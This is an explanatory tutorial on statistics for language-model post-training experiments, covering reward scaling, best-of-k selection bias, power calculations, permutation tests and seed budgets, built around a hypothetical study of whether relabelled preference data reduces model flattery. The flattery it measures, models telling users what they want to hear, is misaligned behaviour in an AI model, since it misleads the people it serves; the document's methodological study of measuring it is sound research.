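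Relabelling can also change the scale of the rewards. If it multiplies every margin by c, the penalised objective E[r] − β × KL, where E[r] is the average reward, becomes

E[c × r] − β × KL = c × (E[r] − (β/c) × KL)

The c outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy scores highest, so doubling the margins has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

More consistent labels can produce larger margins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the margin is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. If labellers choose the better response 70% of the time, the margin is 0.85. If a more careful team chooses it 85% of the time, the margin is 1.73, about twice as large, even though both teams favour the same response.

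This could be enough to produce the flattery result. Suppose that the starting model flatters half the time on every prompt, and that the original reward model favours candour by the same small margin on every prompt, so the optimal policy flatters 40% of the time. The odds of flattery have fallen from 1 to 2/3. Doubling the margins applies the same factor again, which gives odds of 4/9 and a flattery rate of 31%. The group would see a fall of 9 points even though the new reward model ranks all responses exactly as the old one did. Halving β with the original data would have produced the same fall.

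The claim about the average would still be true in this case, since the relabelled data does reduce flattery under the group's recipe. But the group's explanation would be wrong, because the old labels never rewarded agreement.

Measuring how often the starting model flattered helps to test this. If it flattered 35% of the time and the original training raised the rate to 40%, doubling the margins would raise it to about 45%, so a sharper version of the old preferences couldn't explain a fall to 30%.

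### Reward variance and the speed of training

The formula describes the policy that training would eventually reach, but many runs stop well before that. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied how the reward model affects the speed of training.

They focus on reward variance, the variance of the rewards for a policy's responses to a single prompt. Multiplying all rewards by c multiplies this variance by c². They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start. All else equal, an eightfold fall in V would double this lower bound. When the policy's likely responses all earn nearly the same reward, the rewards provide little basis for favouring one over another. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small updates, so they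 also tested the idea on real models.

Razin and colleagues trained five reward models to guide Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. A stronger reward model supplied all the preference labels and served as the measure of true reward. The five models' training datasets differed only in how many of the compared responses came from Pythia. A sixth reward model ranked all responses exactly as the stronger model did, but its rewards were a thousand times smaller on half of the prompts.

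The sixth reward model was perfectly accurate, yet it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. Across the six, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in training reward after one epoch, and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The correlation with true reward fell to 0.41 for a smaller Pythia model, and to 0.26 when that model had different supervised training. Reward variance therefore predicts the gain in training reward better than the gain in true reward.

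### Comparing arms at equal KL

Putting both arms' rewards on the same scale is a sensible precaution. Razin and colleagues normalized each reward model's scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both computed over 5,000 responses (ten sampled for each of 500 prompts).

Normalisation doesn't fully equalise the margins, because the overall standard deviation includes differences between prompts, which depend partly on the arbitrary constants C(x). After normalisation, the average variance within a prompt ranged from 0.31 to 0.63 among the five trained reward models. The typical spread of rewards within a prompt was therefore 1.4 times as large for the model with the highest variance as for the one with the lowest, which has roughly the same effect as dividing β by 1.4.

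The flattery group should instead divide by the typical standard deviation within a prompt. Razin and colleagues tried this too, and the policy still tended to learn more slowly from the reward models that had low variance under the first method. Normalisation reduces the problem but doesn't guarantee equally strong optimisation in both arms.

The group can check this by training each arm at several values of β, such as 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, and plotting the flattery rate against the policy's KL from the starting model. If relabelling only sharpened the rewards, both arms should lie on the same curve. In the example above, counting only the choice between flattery and candour, the policy that flatters 40% of the time has a KL of 0.020 and the one that flatters 31% of the time has a KL of 0.076. The original arm would reach that second point with half the β. If the content of the labels matters,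 the relabelled arm should flatter less than the original arm at the same KL. Each point varies from run to run, so one run at each β could give a misleading curve.

This approach also works for DPO, which has no separate rewards to normalise. Checkpoints saved during training can add points to the plot with little extra compute, although all the points from one run share that run's random variation.

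Comparing runs at equal KL instead of equal steps can reverse their ranking. Razin and colleagues found that a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance looked worse than less accurate ones after the same number of epochs. But it reached a given true reward with a much smaller KL, so it looked better when they plotted reward against KL.

Equal KL isn't a perfectly neutral standard either. Some of a policy's KL can come from longer answers or more lists, which leaves less for changes in how often it flatters. The data also affects how far the policy moves, so matching KL removes part of the data's total effect. The group should report comparisons at both equal steps and equal KL, because the first shows the effect of swapping only the dataset and the second helps explain it.

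### Why benchmark accuracy didn't settle the result

The 17 PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues suggest that it isn't enough to check that the two arms' reward models are equally accurate. All 17 experiments started from the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | *RewardBench 2* score | Policy's average score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu 3, trained on matching prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
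| Two built on Tülu 3, trained only on Skywork data | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three trained on deliberately reversed preferences | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three most accurate reward models barely improved the policy. Among the nine matched reward models, the best policy came from one that scored only about 55. However, the nine policies differed by at most 1.2 points, and this may be mostly noise, because two of the nine reward models had identical listed settings and their policies still differed by 0.8 points.

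As with reward models that differ only in their seeds, equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal effects on the policy. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the margins, so one of two equally accurate reward models could change the policy more than the other.

The policy scores are also harder to compare because each comes from the best intermediate checkpoint across several hyperparameter settings. If a policy improved and then got worse, only its peak counts, so this selection may hide differences that a fixed stopping point would reveal. One reward model trained on reversed preferences scored about 22, below the 25 expected from guessing, yet the policy trained with it scored 54.2, almost the same as the starting model. That score may come from an early checkpoint, saved before training did much damage.

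### The best of several equal runs

Selecting the best run creates a bias that we can calculate. Suppose k runs of one recipe have true scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ_run. The best one is expected to exceed the mean by a_k × σ_run, where

a_k = k × ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from it falls below z. The last column below uses a σ_run of 4.4 points, the estimate from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*.

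| Runs to choose from | a_k | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.5 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.8 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.2 points |

If the group trained five models on the relabelled data, kept the one that flattered least and compared it with a single original run, it should expect a fall of about 5 points even if relabelling did nothing. That is half of the fall it observed. Trying five learning rates that all work equally well gives the same bias as five deliberate reruns.

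Testing the selected model on new prompts removes only part of its apparent advantage. With 2.4 points of evaluation noise in addition to a σ_run of 4.4, the best of five runs would appear to flatter 5.8 points less than average. On new prompts the advantage would shrink to about 4.5 points and stay there, because the selected model really does flatter less than the others. The group would have to train new models to find out that the recipe is no better.

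Picking the best of five runs in both arms cancels the selection bias only if σ_run is the same in both. If relabelling left the average unchanged but raised σ_run from 2 points to 6, the relabelled arm would still appear to flatter 4.7 points less.

The bias also depends on what the group selects for. If it picks the run with the best helpfulness score, and helpfulness correlates with low flattery across runs (correlation ρ), the expected bias in flattery is ρ × a_k × σ_run. With a correlation of 0.5 and five runs, the bias is about 2.6 points.

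In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss out of 100 reduced test loss by a median of only 0.003 compared with a middling seed, perhaps because validation and test loss were weakly correlated. By comparison, the best architecture's test loss was 0.039 lower than a simple linear probe's when both used a middling seed. The best seed on the test data was often much better than the chosen one, so selecting on the test data would have produced a much larger apparent gain.

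### Selection in published recipes

*Tulu 3* (2024) reports that supervised fine-tuning scores varied noticeably between seeds, and its final supervised models are the best single runs. With the default seed, the 8B model averaged 59.9 and the 70B model 71.8. The best weight-averaged combinations of two seeds reached 60.2 and 72.5, and the best single runs were comparable. Selection therefore probably added less than a point, although a single behaviour could vary more than an average over many tests. Even so, a group that trains one model on new data and compares it with the released model is at a disadvantage, because only the released model was selected from multiple runs.

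Selecting the best of many runs can produce a large gain. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports many BERT runs that differed only in their random seeds. On some datasets, the best runs were competitive with newer models that had better pretraining. A researcher who saw only the best BERT run could have credited a new method with an improvement that came from the choice of seed.

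Researchers can also select among checkpoints. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the best of ten usually beats their average by less than the best of ten separate runs would, but the gap grows if scores fluctuate during training. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) reports both the best checkpoint and an average over ten consecutive checkpoints. Averaging reduces the noise, but the ten-checkpoint window moves back by one if the last checkpoint scores more than 2% below the mean of the previous nine. This rule favours good results because it can exclude a late collapse from the average.

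*Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) avoids this choice by evaluating each run's final checkpoint after a fixed number of steps, whatever its validation score. The flattery group could do the same, or it could fix a target KL in advance and use the first checkpoint that reaches it.

### Equal tuning budgets

If the group tunes its settings for the relabelled data, it should also tune them for the original data, with the same grid of settings, the same number of runs per setting and the same selection rule. That rule shouldn't be based on the flattery rate. For example, *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compares optimisers (the algorithms that compute each update) by sweeping the learning rate separately for each starting model and optimiser, then training three seeds at each selected rate.

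The runs used for tuning shouldn't also supply the final result. Suppose four learning rates are equally good and the group tests each with five seeds. With a σ_run of 4.4, the best average would look about 2 points better than it should. *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026) removes this bias. It tunes four architectures over four learning rates with five seeds each, 80 runs in all, then trains each architecture at the selected rate with ten new seeds.

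Even a fair tuning procedure involves luck, because another search might have chosen different settings. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured this on five tasks in image recognition, language and biology. They ran each of several search methods 20 times while holding the other random choices fixed. On average, the choice of hyperparameters caused about as much variance as the random starting weights.

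A group that tunes once and reuses the settings for k runs therefore has runs that share the luck of that search. If these runs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²/k + [(k − 1)/k] × ρσ²

where σ² is the variance of a single run. More runs shrink the first term but not the second. With a σ of 4.4 points and a ρ of 0.2, the standard error can never fall below about 2 points, the same as for five fully independent runs.

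Repeating the hyperparameter search for every run would solve this, but Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours to produce 100 fully independent results this way, compared with 21 hours for 100 results that reused one search. As a compromise, they recommend tuning once and randomising everything else, including the data split, the data order and the starting weights. On their tasks, 100 such runs were as informative as between 2 and 100 independent ones. When only the starting weights varied, 100 runs were never more informative than about two independent ones.

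If the flattery group uses the same hyperparameters in both arms, some of the luck in the search cancels out of the difference, but the settings may favour the data on which the group tuned them. If possible, the group should try both shared and separately tuned settings, and be wary of a fall in flattery that appears under only one of them.

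## How many reruns a causal claim needs

Even with both arms tuned fairly, the flattery group needs enough runs to distinguish the effect of relabelling from random variation between runs. The number depends on how much runs vary and on the smallest effect the group wants to detect.

### The power formula

Suppose each arm has n runs, and scores within an arm have standard deviation σ. The difference between the two arms' averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The group will claim an effect if the observed difference exceeds z_α/2 standard errors in either direction, where α is the probability it accepts of claiming an effect when the data has none. An α of 5% gives a z_α/2 of 1.96.

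Now suppose the true effect is Δ. Observed differences scatter around Δ, and the group wants at most a fraction β of them to fall short of the threshold. For 80% power, β is 20%, and Δ must lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. That number is z_β. So

Δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × σ√(2/n)

and solving for n gives

n ≈ 2 × [(z_α/2 + z_β) × σ/Δ]²

Detecting an effect of size Δ with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power takes about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)² runs per arm, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of runs. Raising the power to 90% takes about a third more. Testing ten behaviours at 80% power takes about 70% more runs if the 5% threshold is divided by ten to limit false alarms.

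The formula assumes that σ is known. Usually the group has to estimate σ from the same few runs, so it should replace the normal distribution with the t distribution, which accounts for the added uncertainty. The threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to 2.31 with five runs per arm, 2.78 with three and 4.30 with two. This table gives the runs per arm needed for 80% power after the correction, with the uncorrected number in brackets. The σ of 4.4 is the estimate from the Greek study.

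| σ | Effect of 2 points | Effect of 5 points | Effect of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6 (4) | 3 (1) | 2 (1) |
| 2 points | 17 (16) | 4 (3) | 3 (1) |
| 4.4 points | 77 (76) | 14 (13) | 5 (4) |

σ here is the spread of measured scores, so it includes evaluation noise. If the flattery group's σ_run is 4.4 points and each run answers its own 400 prompts, σ is √(4.4² + 2.4²), or about 5 points. Detecting a 10-point effect then takes six runs per arm, and detecting a 5-point effect takes 17. Using 4,000 prompts per run would save only one of the six.

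The group actually used one run per arm. Even if it had known that σ was 5 points, it would have had only a 29% chance of detecting a true 10-point effect. The 10-point fall it observed has a p-value of about 0.16.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, do such a calculation for two variants of a reinforcement-learning algorithm that controls a simulated runner. Five runs of each gave a p-value of 0.10. They calculated that five runs would miss an effect of the observed size 51% of the time and that ten would miss it 19% of the time. Ten runs of each then gave a p-value of 0.0037. Their power figures match a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. Detecting the same effect by the two-sided standard in the table above takes about 13 runs per arm.

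### The smallest p-value a few runs can give

A permutation test, like the one that regrouped the 15 Greek scores, needs very few assumptions. It computes the gap between the two arms for every possible division of the scores, and the p-value is the share of divisions with a gap at least as large as the observed one. With few runs there are few divisions, which limits how small the p-value can be.

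| Runs per arm | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With three runs per arm, the test can't reach the 5% level even if every relabelled run produces less flattery than every original run. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* reports complete separation between its two arms on every metric, but a related rank-based test gave p = 0.10 each time. The paper rightly notes that this is the lowest p-value possible with three runs per arm and shouldn't be read as a null result.

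A one-sided test halves the smallest possible p-value. *SWE-Trail* (2026) compares ways of collecting training data for coding agents, with three runs per method on a 124-billion-parameter model. On both benchmarks, every run with one method beat every run with another, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05. A one-sided test is fair only if the researchers chose the direction before seeing the results. Both benchmarks also scored the same six models, so they don't count as two independent experiments.

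Another option is to add runs. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) trained models against answer keys written by a language model and against reference keys, first with three seeds per arm and then with three more to get past the limit. The best of the six runs with model-written keys scored 0.764 and the worst of the six with reference keys scored 0.904, which gives a two-sided permutation p-value of 0.002. Adding runs after looking at the results normally raises the false-alarm rate, because each look is another chance for a false positive. It didn't here, because this permutation test could not have produced a significant result with three runs per arm.

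### What a t-test assumes

A t-test can reach significance with three runs per arm. Suppose the flattery rates are 41%, 40% and 39% in the original runs and 31%, 30% and 29% in the relabelled ones. The permutation p-value is 0.10, but the t-test gives about 0.0003. Once every run in one arm scores higher than every run in the other, widening the gap doesn't lower the permutation p-value. The t-test compares the 10-point gap with the small spread within each arm, but this relies on the runs being independent and their scores being normally distributed.

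Three runs per arm are too few to check whether the results follow a normal distribution. If relabelling had no effect, but each run in both arms had a one-in-three chance of going wrong and flattering about 40% of the time instead of 30%, then 2.2% of experiments would have three bad runs in one arm and three good runs in the other. That is far more than the 0.03% suggested by a p-value of 0.0003.

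Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm and got a p-value of 0.031, which was a false alarm. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm in about one of twenty such comparisons. When they repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm into small groups, the t-test's false-alarm rate was slightly above 5%, which they suspect was because the scores seemed to form two clusters. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, had a rate of about 10% with five runs per group. They advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs.

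A t-test may also ignore run-to-run variation in one arm. *RealGuard* (2026) trained safety classifiers at three sizes, with three seeds per size, and compared their average scores with those of an existing classifier, GuardReasoner. The improvements of 1.0 to 1.8 points had p-values of 0.004 to 0.006 before correction for multiple tests. The paper states that it treats GuardReasoner's score as fixed, so the result supports a claim only about that checkpoint. If GuardReasoner's training varied as much as RealGuard's, comparing the two recipes would halve the t-statistics and raise the p-values to about 0.02.

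The standard t-test also assumes that σ is the same in both arms. A data intervention can change σ, for instance by preventing bad runs, so Welch's version is a safer default. It calculates

t = (difference between averages) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the arms' estimated standard deviations and n₁ and n₂ their numbers of runs. With equal numbers of runs, t is the same as in the standard test, but Welch's test raises the threshold if the spreads differ. The two rewards in *Why2Speak* had standard deviations of 9.1 and 2.4 points across three runs each, so the threshold rises from 2.8 standard errors to about 3.8. The choice matters most when the arm with fewer runs is also the more variable one, because the standard test then underestimates the standard error.

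### A pilot measures σ poorly

All these calculations need a value for σ, and a small pilot study gives only a very rough estimate. The next table shows the 95% interval for σ when the pilot estimate is 4.4 points, and the runs per arm needed to detect a 10-point effect if σ is at either end of that interval.

| Runs in the pilot | 95% interval for σ | Runs per arm needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 to 27.7 points | 3 to about 120 |
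| 5 | 2.6 to 12.6 points | 3 to 27 |
| 10 | 3.0 to 8.0 points | 3 to 12 |
| 20 | 3.3 to 6.4 points | 4 to 8 |

If scores follow a bell curve, 63% of three-run pilots underestimate σ, so most groups that plan from such a pilot will choose too few runs. Colas and colleagues consider a five-run pilot that gives an estimate of 0.6 when σ is really 1, which is a fairly ordinary error. To detect an effect of 0.9, researchers who relied on it would choose 7 runs per arm instead of 17, and their power would be a little under 50% instead of the planned 80%.

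Colas and colleagues recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs and a final sample larger than the formula gives. For post-training, that pilot would often cost more than the experiment. A group that can only afford a small pilot should at least calculate power using a σ well above the pilot's estimate.

### A seed budget for speech recognition

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) used the variation they measured between seeds to make a table of how many runs to do. They fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a language model that transcribes speech, and measured how unequally its errors fell on different demographic groups. They varied how strongly the model compresses audio and trained the standard setting with six seeds.

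In a grid of three seeds and three compression settings, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. For the gender and age gaps, compression accounted for most of the variation. The reported permutation p-value for the ethnicity result, 0.009, seems too low. If the test used only those nine runs, there are only 36 distinguishable arrangements, so the p-value can't be below about 0.028.

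Validation on speech like the training data would have missed the variation between seeds. The six seeds' error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on such speech, but by 8.57 on Common Voice, a more varied collection. Expanding the accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998 made the confidence interval for one model nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

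The budget uses two measures of inequality. The ratio is the worst group's error rate divided by the best group's, and the normalised gap is the difference between those two rates divided by the overall rate.

| Measure | σ | Runs per arm to detect 0.5 | Runs per arm to detect 1.0 | Smallest gap between single runs that exceeds seed variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, normalised gap | 0.108 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
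| Ethnicity, ratio | 0.278 | 5 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Accent, ratio | 1.219 | 94 | 24 | 3.38 |
| Gender, ratio | 0.193 | 3 | 1 | 0.53 |

The three one-run entries come from the formula without the t correction. For the first row, 15.7 × (0.108/0.5)² is 0.73, which rounds up to 1. But σ can't be estimated from one run per arm, so the 0.108 would have to come from elsewhere, on the assumption that it applies to both arms. If σ is estimated from the experiment itself, those entries rise to two or three runs.

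The borrowed value of σ is uncertain too. An estimate of 0.108 from six runs has a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.25, and at the upper end, detecting a gap of 0.5 would require six runs per arm. σ also changes with the recipe. When Ginjala and colleagues increased the training data from 460 to 960 hours, the number of runs required for the ethnicity ratio fell from five to one. They warn that the entries are accurate only to an order of magnitude and that each training regime needs its own estimate.

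### Behaviours that appear only in some runs

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained a language model from scratch with eight seeds. Five runs ended with a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, and the paper counts them as failures. The relevant measure for such a recipe is the share of runs that fail.

Suppose that share is p. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If one run in three fails, three clean runs in a row happen 30% of the time. To find the highest failure rate that n clean runs leave plausible, we can set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

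upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This one-sided 95% bound is 63% for three clean runs, 45% for five and 26% for ten. Getting it below 10% requires 29 clean runs. In the emergent misalignment experiments with two seeds per model, the bound would be 78% even if both runs were clean.

Fisher's exact test compares the failure rates of two arms. It takes the total number of failures as given and calculates how often a random division of the runs into arms would be at least as uneven as the observed one. With three runs per arm, three failures against none gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10, the same limit as before. With five runs per arm, four failures against none gives 0.048, and three against none gives 0.17. If one run in three fails on the original data and relabelling prevents every failure, the group needs 19 runs per arm for an 80% chance of a significant result.

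In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on arithmetic using reinforcement learning with randomly assigned rewards. Four of the eight runs that started from a checkpoint early in mid-training (a late stage of pretraining on more selective data) rose from 13.5% accuracy to between 59.0% and 77.5%. The average gain was 26.8 points, so it describes a typical run badly.

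Runs from the last checkpoint before mid-training gained only 4.3 points on average, so none of the eight could have reached 59%. But the difference between four successes in eight runs and none in eight has a two-sided p-value of 0.077. The mid-training checkpoint also had the largest average gain of the twelve tested, and only three of the twelve gained more than 10 points. The paper has further evidence from other tasks and models, but these 16 runs alone don't establish a sudden change between the two checkpoints.

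Mao and colleagues also trained both checkpoints on identical stored responses with identical random rewards, 16 times each. On responses from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. But a single run of the later checkpoint, which rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, accounted for about 92% of that checkpoint's total gain. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. Three runs picked at random from the 16 would miss the exceptional one 81% of the time, and a researcher who saw only those three would probably conclude that nothing had happened.

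### Why underpowered studies exaggerate

Low power also inflates the effects that researchers report. A statistically significant estimate can have the wrong sign, which Gelman and Carlin (2014) call a type S error in *Beyond Power Calculations*, or the wrong magnitude, which they call a type M error.

Suppose relabelling lowers flattery by 5 points and σ is also 5 points. With one run per arm, the observed difference must be at least 13.9 points to be significant, so every significant result overstates the size of the effect by a factor of at least 2.8. The next table shows what happens with more runs, treating σ as known.

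| Runs per arm | Power | Average size of a significant estimate | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 17.2 points | 3.4 times |
| 5 | 35% | 8.3 points | 1.7 times |
| 17 | 83% | 5.5 points | 1.1 times |

With one run per arm, about 3.5% of significant results would also have the wrong sign and suggest that relabelling increases flattery.

Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child (p = 0.015). Research on sex ratios suggests that any true difference is well under 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, a significant result from this survey would exaggerate it about eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

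The flattery group shouldn't put its observed 10-point fall into the power formula. If the group followed up because the fall looked impressive, 10 points is probably an overestimate, and an experiment designed to detect a fall that large would be too small. Gelman and Carlin recommend taking a plausible effect size from outside evidence, such as earlier relabelling experiments. They also warn against planning around the smallest effect that would matter in practice, since the true effect may be even smaller.

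Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, writes that he wouldn't normally use these calculations himself, because he prefers not to summarise results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, given how strongly the original paper recommends them. Gelman's preference does suggest a way to avoid the exaggeration, which comes from selecting significant results. If every group published its estimate and interval whatever the outcome, the estimates would be noisy but correct on average.

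### How many seeds published studies use

The best-known count of papers that use a single random seed comes from Bethard (2022), *We need to talk about random seeds*, and covers only language-processing papers from 2015 to 2021. Bethard searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, for papers that mention both neural networks and random seeds. Of the 85 relevant papers, 24 used a single fixed seed. The true share was probably higher, because the search missed papers that never mentioned a seed, and many of those would have used only one.

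*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Bui, Savova and Wang, 2025) cites Bethard's survey as showing that over half the papers used seeds in risky ways. The survey found that 28% of the papers relied on one seed, but the larger figure also includes another 24 papers that compared methods over several seeds. Bethard calls these risky because they varied only the seed, when a fair comparison of two methods should vary the other hyperparameters too.

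Bui and colleagues' own experiment shows why no fixed number of seeds suits every study. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.07 points on a test of duplicate questions and 18.2 points on a small test of logical inference. They call these figures variances, but their formula takes a square root.

Current papers still often use one to three runs, usually because of cost. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes single runs as common practice in pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) calls comparisons across several seeds rare for large fine-tuned models, and uses three. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses three seeds for a few representative settings and single runs for the full tables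 of results. The number of runs can also fall as models grow. For one set of models, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) uses three to five seeds at sizes up to 64 million parameters and one to three at the two larger sizes.

*SPICE* (2026) uses one seed per configuration because the researchers preferred to use their compute for tuning hyperparameters. They also cite a related study in which validation loss had a standard deviation of at most 0.011 across four seeds, and they follow that study in reporting losses to two decimal places. But with a standard deviation of 0.011, two single runs have to differ by about 0.03 before the difference is significant, so a reported difference of 0.01 or 0.02 could be noise. The argument from low variance is also weaker for post-training, because validation loss averages over millions of tokens, while a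 behaviour such as flattery may depend on a few decisions near a threshold.

### When one run per arm is enough

A large effect needs no reruns if σ is known and small compared with the effect. With one run per arm, the observed gap has to exceed about 2.8σ (1.96 × √2 × σ) to be significant. For an 80% chance of seeing such a gap, the true effect has to be about 4σ.

| σ | Gap needed for significance | True effect needed for 80% power |
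|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 2 points | 5.5 points | 7.9 points |
| 4.4 points | 12.2 points | 17.4 points |

People tend to underestimate how much single runs can differ by chance. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* warns against interpreting differences of about one chrF++ point between single runs. But its standard deviations across seeds, 0.62 to 0.97 points, imply that differences as large as 1.7 to 2.7 points could be noise.

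In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026), one run of each model would have been enough, though the researchers needed repeated runs to know this. Two model designs differed in perplexity by 0.40 to 1.05, while the standard deviation across four seeds per model was at most 0.08. The smallest gap was therefore at least five times the standard deviation, so almost any single pair of runs would have given the right answer.

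*The learner who does not learn* (2026) makes the argument without an estimate of σ. It describes language models trained as tutors to score well on a teaching metric, with one run for each adapter size. The tutoring collapsed in 100% of cases at every size, and the paper reports the same collapse on 200 new cases. The new cases confirm that the saved models are bad, but they give little evidence about whether another run would collapse too. The separate runs are better evidence, since each had its own random starting weights and all gave the same result.

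A value of σ measured elsewhere is useful only if it comes from the same behaviour, a similar recipe and a similar model. It should also hold for both arms and be based on enough runs to suggest that occasional failures are unlikely. For the flattery group, a 10-point gap between single runs would be significant only if σ were below 3.6 points. Since 400 prompts contribute 2.4 points of evaluation noise, σ_run would have to be below about 2.7.

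## Getting more evidence from a small compute budget

A group that doesn't have the compute for every run it needs will look for stages to reuse. The flattery group might train one reward model per arm and five policies against each. The five policies in an arm aren't five independent runs, because they share a reward model. A difference between the arms could come from the data or from chance variation in training the two reward models, and training more policies can't separate the two.

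Suppose σ_RM is the standard deviation in the flattery rate that comes from retraining the reward model, and σ_pol the standard deviation that reinforcement learning adds. With a reward models per arm and b policies for each, the arm's average has variance

σ_RM²/a + σ_pol²/(ab)

Training more policies per reward model shrinks only the second term. Suppose σ_RM is 3 points and σ_pol is 4. With one reward model and five policies per arm, the difference between arms has a standard error of 4.9 points, and adding more policies can't bring it below 4.2. With five reward models per arm and one policy for each, the standard error is 3.2 points.

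A t-test that treats the policies as independent runs would hide the problem, because it measures only the spread among policies that share a reward model. If relabelling had no effect, such a test at the 5% level would give a false positive in about 27% of experiments with five policies per arm, and in 57% with 20. The group should average the policies for each reward model and count each average as one observation. DPO avoids the problem because every run learns directly from the preferences.

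### Reward models or policies

If a reward model costs c_RM and a policy costs c_pol, the number of policies per reward model that gives the most precision for the money is

b = √(c_RM σ_pol² / (c_pol σ_RM²))

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports the compute used by a conventional pipeline with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Training the reward model takes about 4 hours on eight A100 GPUs (32 GPU-hours), and training the policy takes about 12 hours on 16 GPUs (192 GPU-hours). With σ_RM = 3 and σ_pol = 4, the formula gives b = 0.54. Since each reward model needs at least one policy, b can't be below 1, so every policy should get its own newly trained reward model. The next table compares some designs, leaving out evaluation noise.

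| Reward models per arm | Policies per reward model | GPU-hours for both arms | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1,984 | 4.9 points |
| 2 | 2 | 1,664 | 4.1 points |
| 3 | 1 | 1,344 | 4.1 points |
| 5 | 1 | 2,240 | 3.2 points |

Three complete runs per arm give a more precise answer than five policies that share a reward model, and they cost a third less.

The group can make this choice without accurate estimates of σ_RM and σ_pol. A fresh reward model for each policy beats two policies per reward model whenever c_RM σ_pol² is less than 2 c_pol σ_RM². With these compute requirements, that holds unless σ_pol is more than about 3.5 times σ_RM. The difference in compute may be even larger in smaller projects. In *ResponseRank* (2025), a full reward-model run took about 1.5 hours on one H100, while the PPO runs in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) took 24 to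 48 hours on four H100s. These are separate projects, but if one group's runs used these amounts of compute, a fresh reward model would add less than 2% to the compute for each policy.

The reward model can also take more compute to train than the policy. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on 400,000 examples in 6 hours, then a PPO policy on 5,000 examples in 10 minutes, both on the same eight H100s. With the same σ values as before, the best b is 8, and training eight policies per reward model roughly halves the compute needed for a given precision. But policies trained for ten minutes may have little time to diverge from one another. If σ_pol were only 1 point, the best b would be 2.

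To estimate the two σ values, a group needs at least two reward models with at least two policies each. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) separated similar components for reward functions that a language model wrote as code. The researchers first varied the reinforcement-learning seed with one reward function fixed, then varied the reward function with one seed fixed. Each estimate depends on the function or seed that was held fixed, so they treat these results as a rough guide and also trained all 25 combinations of five reward functions and five seeds. In simple grid-world games, the choice of reward function usually caused much more variation than the training seed. Coded rewards differ from reward models fitted to preferences, so the proportions may not carry over.

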